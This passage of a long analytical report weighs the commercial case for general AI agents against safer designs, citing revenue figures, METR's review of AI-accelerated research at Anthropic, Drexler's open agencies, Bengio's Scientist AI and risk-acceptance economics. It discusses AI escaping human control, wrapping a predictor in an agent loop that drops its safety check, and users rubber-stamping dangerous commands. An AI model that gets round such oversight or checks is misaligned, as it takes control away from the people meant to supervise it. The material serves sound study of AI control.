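Most reports give annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on Bloomberg's reporting. By October 2026 it had reached $50 billion. Earlier reports had put it about $20 billion higher, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), so leaked figures like these deserve some caution.

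Anthropic grew faster from a smaller base. Its 2025 revenue was about $10 billion, and in May 2026 it announced an annualized rate of more than $47 billion, according to 赵, in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*. A firmer figure is the $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 reported in its S-1, which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports this figure and notes that the company has no advertising business.

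Agent products seem to be a major reason for the growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI. 赵 describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the main driver of the company's rise. At an OpenAI staff meeting that summer, finance chief Sarah Friar and board chairman Bret Taylor credited the company's growth to a new family of models and two agent products, Codex for writing software and ChatGPT Work for businesses. Friar told staff that July had outdone the whole second quarter in annualized recurring revenue. La República's *Ingresos anualizados de OpenAI superan los US$40.000 millones antes de OPI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Spanish, also reports a sharp rise in demand for both products.

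Agents can be compared with chat subscriptions only indirectly, because a ChatGPT subscriber may be paying for conversation, for dots or for both. According to 凤凰网's report on an internal OpenAI memo that Bloomberg obtained, the company's annualized revenue rose by more than 20% in July, while the part from business customers rose by 32%. The rest of its revenue, which includes most individual subscriptions, must therefore have grown more slowly. This is only a clue about agents, since businesses also buy chat and individuals also buy coding agents. Chat is still expanding, as Bloomberg also named subscriptions and a new advertising business among the sources of growth.

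Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. OpenAI became known for a chatbot, while much of Anthropic's growth comes from coding tools. This difference is consistent with agents earning more than chat, but the companies differ in many other ways, and a small company can multiply its revenue more easily than a large one.

Most of the products behind these numbers are closer to services than to general agents, since Codex and Claude Code usually stop when they finish a defined task. Their success is good evidence that customers will pay for AI that acts instead of only giving advice, which weakens the commercial case for tool AI but not for Drexler's services. OpenAI launched dots, which are closer to general agents, only after most of the growth described here.

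### What the companies have promised to earn

Frontier developers have committed to spending far more than they earn. Estimates of what Anthropic owes vary widely, presumably because they include different contracts. Rijo counts at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft for computing. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) describes a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk" of commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

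The real schedule will be different, but if Anthropic had to pay the $800 billion in equal parts over ten years, the bill would be $80 billion a year, not counting staff costs. That is well above the $47 billion annual revenue rate it announced in May.

Anthropic isn't short of cash at present. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from the rising value of Anthropic's stock, which forced the company to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. Cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and the company had $131 billion on hand. Its revenue now exceeds its computing costs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

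A share listing raises the target again, because new shareholders pay for future profits. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in the summer of 2026, or about 17 times its annualized revenue in October. Suppose an investor at that price wants OpenAI's annual profit eventually to reach 5% of the valuation. If OpenAI keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit, it would need about $213 billion of revenue a year, more than four times the October figure. At a valuation of $2 trillion, it would need $500 billion.

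Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that by September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list at multitrillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify them. Anthropic filed publicly in October, and OpenAI is likely to follow in 2027. Mills also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. She argues that developers can profit from that investment only by staying ahead of competitors.

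The companies could pay their bills with money from any product, so none of this favours agents by itself. But agents can let them sell much more computing to each customer. Anthropic's multi-agent research system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a customer who pays by use is charged for all of them. Agents can also work all night, so their use isn't limited by how many answers a person can read in a day.

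Fixed commitments also make caution more expensive. A developer pays the same for its computers whether it releases an agent now or tests it for another six months, but only releasing it now brings in revenue during those months. So a developer that signs such contracts before it knows how safe its next system will be already has a financial reason to release it.

### Customers' profits and cheaper models

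Sales figures show what customers are willing to pay for agents, which may be more than the agents have earned them. A company may buy a coding agent because its competitors have one, or to find out whether it helps. If the company decides a year later that the agent doesn't pay for itself and cancels, the developer loses the revenue and still owes rent on its computers.

Output can be a misleading sign of profit, even for experienced users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. A customer who judged a coding agent by the amount of code could also overestimate the gain, and would still have to subtract the agent's bill to work out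 the profit.

These bills are already driving some customers away. Taylor told OpenAI's staff that heavy users of Claude Code end up with large bills and start looking for alternatives, according to 赵. He had an interest in saying so, since Claude Code is a competitor and he hoped those customers would choose Codex. But OpenAI faces the same pressure. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a model called Kimi K3 that summer and said it beat the leading OpenAI and Anthropic systems on some benchmarks at a lower cost.

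Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Several companies can therefore offer it without having to recover the cost of training it. This makes it hard for a frontier developer to charge much for any job that an open-weight model does well enough.

Price competition weakens the case for building agents if it leaves too little profit to cover the cost of developing them, but it could also push developers toward more ambitious agents. If anyone can buy a cheap service that translates contracts or fixes simple bugs, a frontier developer has to earn its money from work that cheaper models can't do, and much of that work is long and hard to divide into smaller tasks. Its lead lasts only until the cheaper models catch up, so it has to keep building better models.

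### Faster research

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying much the same. He describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI and feeding the results into the next round. According to him, the filing says Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Anthropic's code output suggests that AI helps more when it can act. Anthropic reports that the amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste. It rose more steeply in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer periods. The models also became more capable over these years, so freedom to act can't explain the whole increase. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if Gwern's arguments about slow humans and learning by acting are right.

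The best outside evidence on whether all this code produces better models comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how the evaluators worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

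METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based the published part of this estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

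The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

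METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If the guess is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, which would give Anthropic an extra eight or nine months of progress every year, measured at the old rate. With the estimate of 1.4, AI would give it about four extra months. Either way, the gain is much smaller than an eightfold increase in code might suggest.

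Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might hold research back. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this largely on trust because they can't see the removed evidence. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

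METR disclosed some reasons to be careful with its judgment. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither point indicates which way the estimate might be wrong.

Anthropic described its research speedup more modestly in public than in private. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. The numerical difference was small, but "almost twice as fast" would have given readers a better idea of the speedup. In its companion *Review of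 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

A developer that uses an agent for its own research doesn't have to find a customer, cut its price to match an open-weight model or release the agent at all. It can also keep what it learns to itself. Anthropic, for example, said that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A developer could therefore sell only bounded services to the public and still want a more general agent for its own research.

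Faster research doesn't necessarily bring profit, though. METR measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks and was unsure how far these reflect wider abilities. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. If every developer speeds up by the same amount, customers may get most of the benefit through better models and lower prices.

The doubling also happened without a general agent in charge. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers had seen "signs of life". So far, this fits Drexler's prediction that AI could speed up its own development by automating many separate tasks. But Amdahl's law also limits this speedup. If people spend 40% of a research project's time deciding what to try next, faster agents can't speed the project up more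 than 2.5 times. To go beyond that, a developer has to let AI make some of those decisions, and its research services start to become a general agent.

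## Can a company sell a safer design and keep its customers?

A developer that doesn't want to hand its decisions to one general agent can choose from several other designs. Each removes or weakens some part of agency, and each means giving up some performance, time or revenue. If a general agent fixed 100 faults a month in the insurer's claims software and a safer system with the same budget fixed 90, the safer system's performance would be 10% lower. Some customers would hardly notice a loss of that size, but others would go to a competitor.

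### Separate systems for planning and acting

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes a design that keeps all the abilities of a general agent but divides them among systems, so that no single system sets the goal, makes the plan and carries it out by itself. People give a goal, a budget and any constraints to several generative models, which produce different plans. Other models compare and criticize the plans, and people use the criticism to choose one. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget, while further systems check the results so that people can revise the plan.

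At an insurer, one model might propose rewriting the payments module and another might propose retiring an old database. The directors choose to retire the database, and a migration agent gets six weeks and a fixed budget to move the records. The model that made the plan never works on the software, and the migration agent doesn't help decide what happens next.

Drexler says that one large model could in principle fill every role in an open agency. Customers therefore don't have to accept less capable AI, but they do lose speed and pay for more computing. He accepts that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving. He intends open agencies for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which already need many skills and clear lines of responsibility. He thinks that merging planning, management and auditing into one opaque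 process for such jobs would be expensive and would only seem simpler.

A commenter on the proposal doubted that open agencies would be fast or cheap enough for the work people want from AGI. A defender guessed that the method would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware, because many models would check each other's answers. He thought customers would pay for the extra hardware wherever they were accountable for the harm an AI might do. The cost would depend on how much of the work a company checked this way. By his guess, if planning takes 5% of a job's computing and the company checks only the plans, the total bill rises by 45% to 95%. If it checks every action, the bill is 10 to 20 times as high.

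The defender answered the concern about speed by saying that an AI model could judge the plans against people's preferences. This removes the delay, but the model then makes the choice that a person was supposed to make.

Drexler wrote that people often use AI this way already. For example, a travel service can suggest several trips and then book the one the traveller picks. Claude Code can do something similar on a smaller scale by presenting a plan for approval before it starts, although the same model then does the work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Some of the rejections may be unwise, but people who reject plans this often are probably reading them. This supports Drexler's decision to have people choose between plans.

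### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, wants to remove more agency from AI than Drexler does. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means to act on the world, and argues that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate probabilities.

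The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data *D*, and an inference machine uses the theories to estimate how likely an answer *Y* is, given a question *X*. It adds up the results over every theory *T*, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

*P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*)

Suppose the insurer's software keeps crashing, and the data make it 70% likely that the servers are overloaded and 30% likely that a recent patch is faulty. More memory would have a 90% chance of stopping the crashes in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. The system calculates a 69% chance that more memory will work (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) and gives that figure to an engineer, who decides whether to buy it.

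Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, and people often write in pursuit of their own goals. Scientist AI would instead treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. Its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

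Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that such training would rarely produce a dangerous system. They group possible predictors by their score on the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most that share multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise it. If that share were one in a billion and training could raise it at most a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million.

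The theorem is simple given its assumptions, but it is hard to show that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because a predictor could cause a disaster only through many coordinated errors, and that *C* should be modest because nothing in the training rewards those errors. They acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They also give requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that separates facts from claims.

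Customers who switched to Scientist AI would lose an AI that does the work for them. Scientist AI might also be less skilled, because its safety argument rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for its effects on the world, and coding agents have recently improved so much by learning from the results of their own actions. The argument that Scientist AI could match other systems in accuracy rests on theory and on assumptions that LawZero has not yet tested.

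The loss would be smaller in science. Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle in which the AI proposes the experiments that would best distinguish between competing theories, and people run them and add the results to the data for the next round. If an experiment takes a month, waiting a day for a scientist to approve it adds about 3% to the time.

LawZero has so far had more success attracting funding than customers. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reported that it had raised US$30 million by its launch and more than US$35 million by August 2025. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA. The governments of Canada and Germany provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is a lot for a nonprofit,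 but Anthropic earned about as much every two or three days in the first half of 2026.

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable November 2026 article from Be Giant, describes their first use as a guardrail for other AIs, such as Claude or Gemini. The guardrail would estimate whether an action proposed by the other AI could cause harm, and block it if the risk is too high. The early customers would therefore be people who already use agents. Strong sales would show that these customers will pay to make their agents safer, but not that they would give up using agents.

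Adding a guardrail makes an AI more expensive to run and can make it less useful. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so LawZero would have to keep up with frontier developers on a far smaller budget, or build on their models. Customers would also have to pay for a second capable system. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested other guardrails that rely on prediction and found that their protection varied, that they could reduce task completion, and that they substantially raised computing costs.

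### Turning the predictor into an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that anybody could turn it into an agent with a short program. The program repeatedly queries the predictor for the action an agent would take next to achieve some goal, carries out that action, and adds the result to the next query. The predictor still has no goals or memory, but the program supplies both. The insurer would have something close to the general agent it had decided not to buy if it gave such a program administrator access and the goal of cutting maintenance costs.

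Bengio and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They propose having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer whose estimated risk of harm is too high. They add that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and treaties. The 2026 paper also argues that the goal in a loop like this is in ordinary program code that people can read and audit, whereas a conventional agent may have picked up goals in training that nobody knows about.

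This is a good answer to the fear that an agent will emerge by accident, but a weaker one when a customer wants an agent, because the customer can write the loop and leave out the check. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse to answer such a program, but then loses the sale to a less scrupulous competitor. The more valuable an agent would be, the stronger the temptation to build the loop. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their predictor inside an agent, and they leave the safety of such agents to later work.

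The danger may not require a loop. Drexler's critics used the example of a plan to cure cancer to point out that a written plan can be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues recognize that asking their predictor for plans carries the same risk.

The loop might still make a poor agent, because a predictor that has never learned from the results of its own actions may be worse at long tasks than a model trained on such tasks. In that case fewer customers would build the loop, but those who needed long tasks done would also give up more performance by choosing the safer design.

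### Specialized tools

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would let developers give their systems some agency if they limit the systems' generality or intelligence. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Developers could still build powerful AI as long as it isn't high in all three. Tegmark has made a similar case, and Bengio and colleagues credit his framework as one source of their own account of agency.

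Both men call such systems tool AI, but they use the term more broadly than Karnofsky did. A self-driving car makes its own decisions, so Karnofsky would call it an agent. It counts as tool AI in Aguirre's scheme because it can only drive.

For some work, customers lose nothing by using a specialized system. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. A biologist who needs that shape doesn't benefit from a program that can also negotiate a contract. Companies already sell specialized AI for reading medical scans, discovering drugs and driving.

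Specialized AI services work less well for jobs that span several fields. To settle a disputed injury claim, the insurer may need one system to read the medical records, another to interpret the policy and a third to look for fraud. Staff then have to transfer the findings between systems and may lose information in the process. Building the same reading and reasoning abilities into each system separately is also wasteful, as Ngo argued.

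Developers can reduce that waste by distillation, training a small system on the outputs of a larger one. Bengio and colleagues suggest distilling narrow scientific tools from a general but non-agentic model. These tools are cheap to make, but a developer has to build the general model first and could also sell that model as an agent.

### Agents with limits

Most companies that want a safer product start with a general model and limit what the product can access, how long it can run and which jobs it accepts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. OpenAI made such a decision with Presence, which gets only the access it needs for one customer-service job.

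The best public evidence on how users respond to these limits comes from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve individual actions. Many users turned that off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Some of the increase may be because people who disliked giving an agent freedom were probably less likely to reach 750 sessions.

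Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. That method is plausible for coding, where a user can usually undo a mistake, but it would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers.

By the summer, approval had become a formality for many people. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the approval system switched off. Those approvals could have been correct if nearly all the actions were safe, so the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command during coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

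The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But the decline over a session suggests that frequent requests tire people. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, and announced in October that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. It also stopped charging these customers for the check's extra computing.

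Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. If auto mode caused the whole difference, a team that kept manual approval would produce a fifth fewer pull requests than it could with auto mode (1 − 1/1.25). The true effect is uncertain because teams chose whether to switch, and the most eager may already have been the most productive. Pull request counts, like Anthropic's counts of merged code, also don't measure quality.

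Evidence on task success is weaker. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent and its users were both improving over those months, so these figures don't isolate the effect of less supervision. Still, people were able to intervene less without getting worse results.

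Anthropic's data also suggest a way to keep people involved with fewer interruptions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, only 0.8% seemed irreversible, so an agent that needed approval only for those would stop about 8 times in every 1,000 actions. The figure is rough because Claude classified the actions, often without access to the whole system around them. A series of reversible steps can also add up to a bad result, which is a reason to have people approve the overall plan as well. Since users reject so many plans, they would probably take this more seriously than approving commands one by one.

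### Which work can bear the cost

As with the insurer's patches, human approval causes a larger relative delay when the AI works quickly. Claude Code's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so Claude Code is idle for a quarter of the time if the user takes 15 seconds to respond, and for nearly all of it if the user has gone home for the night. When a drug company spends a day reviewing a month-long experiment, the review takes up only about 3% of the total time.

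Customers should therefore lose little by choosing a safer design for laboratory science, large investments and other work where decisions are few and slow. The same is true where somebody has to take responsibility anyway, such as a doctor who must sign a prescription, and in bounded jobs like customer support, where the customer never wanted an agent that would go beyond the job. A company can probably keep most of these customers, and may gain some whose own clients or insurers demand caution.

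A safer design is at the greatest disadvantage where decisions come too fast for people, as in Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, though a narrow automated service can avoid much of that disadvantage. It is harder to avoid in long projects with many connected steps. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Customers who want an AI that finds its own work, as OpenAI's dots do, would lose the feature they are paying for.

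A frontier developer's own research is one of the cases where using a safer design is a large disadvantage, because the research consists of long projects with many connected steps, and a delay of a few weeks can make the developer lose its lead.

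## How large a risk would stop a developer that had no rivals?

A developer with no close rivals can take as long as it likes and build whichever system it prefers without losing its lead. It may still build a general agent if the agent would earn enough more than a set of services. How much more is enough depends on how likely a catastrophe is, such as loss of human control over AI, and on how heavily the developer weighs harm that falls far beyond itself.

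### The limit on risk

Say the agent is worth *A* to the developer if all goes well, and the service is worth *S*. The agent causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, which the developer counts as a loss of *L*. To keep things simple, the service carries no such risk. The agent's expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, is then

(1 − *r*) × *A* − *r* × *L*

The developer builds the agent if this is more than *S*. Rearranging gives the highest risk it will accept:

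*r* = (*A* − *S*) / (*A* + *L*)

The numerator of the fraction is the safety cost, which is what the developer gives up by choosing the service. The denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

The table uses numbers invented for illustration. *A* is 10 throughout, and *S* is either 4 or, if services improve, 8.

| Loss the developer counts (*L*) | Highest acceptable risk if *S* = 4 | Highest acceptable risk if *S* = 8 |
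|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 20% | 7% |
| 50 | 10% | 3% |
| 110 | 5% | 2% |

"Moderate concern" about catastrophe therefore has two parts, the probability and the weight given to the loss, and knowing a developer's estimate of the probability is not enough to predict what it will do. With *S* at 4, two developers might both put the risk at 15%. If one counts the loss as 20 and the other counts it as 50, only the first builds the agent. A third developer that puts the risk at only 8% but counts the loss as 110 also holds back.

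Better services make every developer in the table more cautious, because they leave less to gain from building an agent. A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If *A* were 100 instead of 10, with *S* at 4, the developer that counts the loss as 50 would accept a risk of up to 64%. As *A* grows, this limit approaches 100%, so for any fixed loss, a large enough prize would lead a developer to accept any risk short of certainty.

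### Whose losses count

A company that considers only its own interests can't lose more than it has, even if it is sued. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company expects to gain $2 trillion from an agent or $0.8 trillion from services, and that a catastrophe would wipe out the agent's gain and cost the company another $1 trillion. It would then build the agent if the risk of catastrophe were below 40%. Counting the lives of its own staff would hardly change this limit. The economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, 5,000 employees add $50 billion to the loss, and the limit falls to 39%.

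If the catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, about 340 million people, the loss at the same $10 million per life is $3,400 trillion. If only the company's gains are counted against that loss, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.04%. That limit is too low, though, because customers and the rest of the economy would also gain from the agent. If society's gains from both the agent and the services were a hundred times the company's, society's limit would be about 3%. That is still less than a tenth of the risk the company would accept if it counted only its own gains and losses.

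Externalities are costs and benefits that fall on other people. Jones writes that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. If the people who run a company care about strangers, they will use a larger *L* than the company's finances alone would imply, but they decide how much larger.

### What extra wealth is worth

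The formula measures gains in money, but people benefit less from each extra dollar as they grow richer. Jones shows how much this matters in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024). He asks what risk of human extinction a planner acting for everybody should accept in return for faster growth.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. The planner keeps using the AI as long as

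*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for the average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, another year of AI costs 6% of a year's consumption and brings 10%, so the planner goes ahead. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less use for extra money. The planner stops when it reaches 10.

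How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*, which is higher for more cautious preferences. When *γ* is 1 (logarithmic preferences), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years, makes people 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. When *γ* is 3, the total risk is 2%.

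In a second model, the planner makes a single choice, to adopt AI or not, and the whole risk comes at once. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Preferences | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly logarithmic (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption isn't worth a 10% risk, because wellbeing has a ceiling and the average American, by Jones's figures, is already six-sevenths of the way to it. If incomes otherwise stood still, a jump to the ceiling would justify a risk of up to 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year will take people much of the rest of the way anyway, which halves the limit to 7.1%.

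Jones's rule has the same form as the developer's formula with *L* at zero, but *A* and *S* measure different things. In his model they include everything that makes life worth living, so a catastrophe already means losing all of *S*, and the agent adds only a little to *S*. In the company's accounts, the agent is worth two and a half times as much as the service. A company that counts profit in dollars also values the last billion as much as the first, which makes it more willing to gamble than even Jones's logarithmic planner.

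*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI that can do all human work and takes over the main decisions. It finds that a benevolent planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop such AI at all if the extinction risk can't be cut to zero. This conclusion changes only if wellbeing has no upper limit.

### If AI also lengthens lives

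The last column of the table shows the strongest economic argument for taking a large risk. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so at a *γ* of 2 the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Giving more weight to the distant future makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but it can make the planner much bolder if AI also lengthens lives. In one of Jones's cases, the acceptable risk then exceeds 90%.

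Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could permanently give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. They could then expect to live another 1,400 years. If *r* is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *r*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If the resulting medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom counts only people now alive. He later adds refinements, such as people caring less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth, which make the answer more cautious.

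Both writers compare having advanced AI with having none. A developer choosing between agents and services faces a different comparison, because services, including specialized tools like AlphaFold, might also bring many of the medical gains. Longer lives are a reason to accept the risk of agents only to the extent that services can't provide them. Suppose services alone could halve the death rate, and agents would then raise growth from 2% to 10%. With *γ* at 2, Jones's formula puts the limit on acceptable risk from adding agents at about 4%, instead of 29%.

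### Paying to lower the risk

So far, we have treated the risk as fixed, but the developer could also spend money to reduce it. Jones (2025) estimates how much society should spend. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. In his main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

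Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk and for how well spending works. On average, the right amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. None of these estimates counts benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes in general.

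A developer would spend less on safety research than society would, since it counts less of the loss. In the example with *A* at 10 and *S* at 4, suppose safety research could cut the agent's risk from 25% to 10%. A developer that counts no loss from catastrophe would build the agent anyway, and the research is worth 1.5 to it. A developer that counts the loss as 20 would have chosen the service, which is worth 4. After the research, the agent is worth 7, so the developer would pay up to 3 for the research and then build the agent. One that counts the loss as 110 would pay nothing, because a 10% risk is still too high. Safety research can therefore lead a fairly cautious developer to build an agent it would otherwise have refused.

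### Waiting to learn

It can also become clearer over time whether the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage there continues. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so it becomes safe to switch more sectors.

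In their worked example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability given new evidence, 20 years without a disaster reduce the 20% to about 8%, and 40 years reduce it to about 3%. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back to older technology after a disaster, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption.

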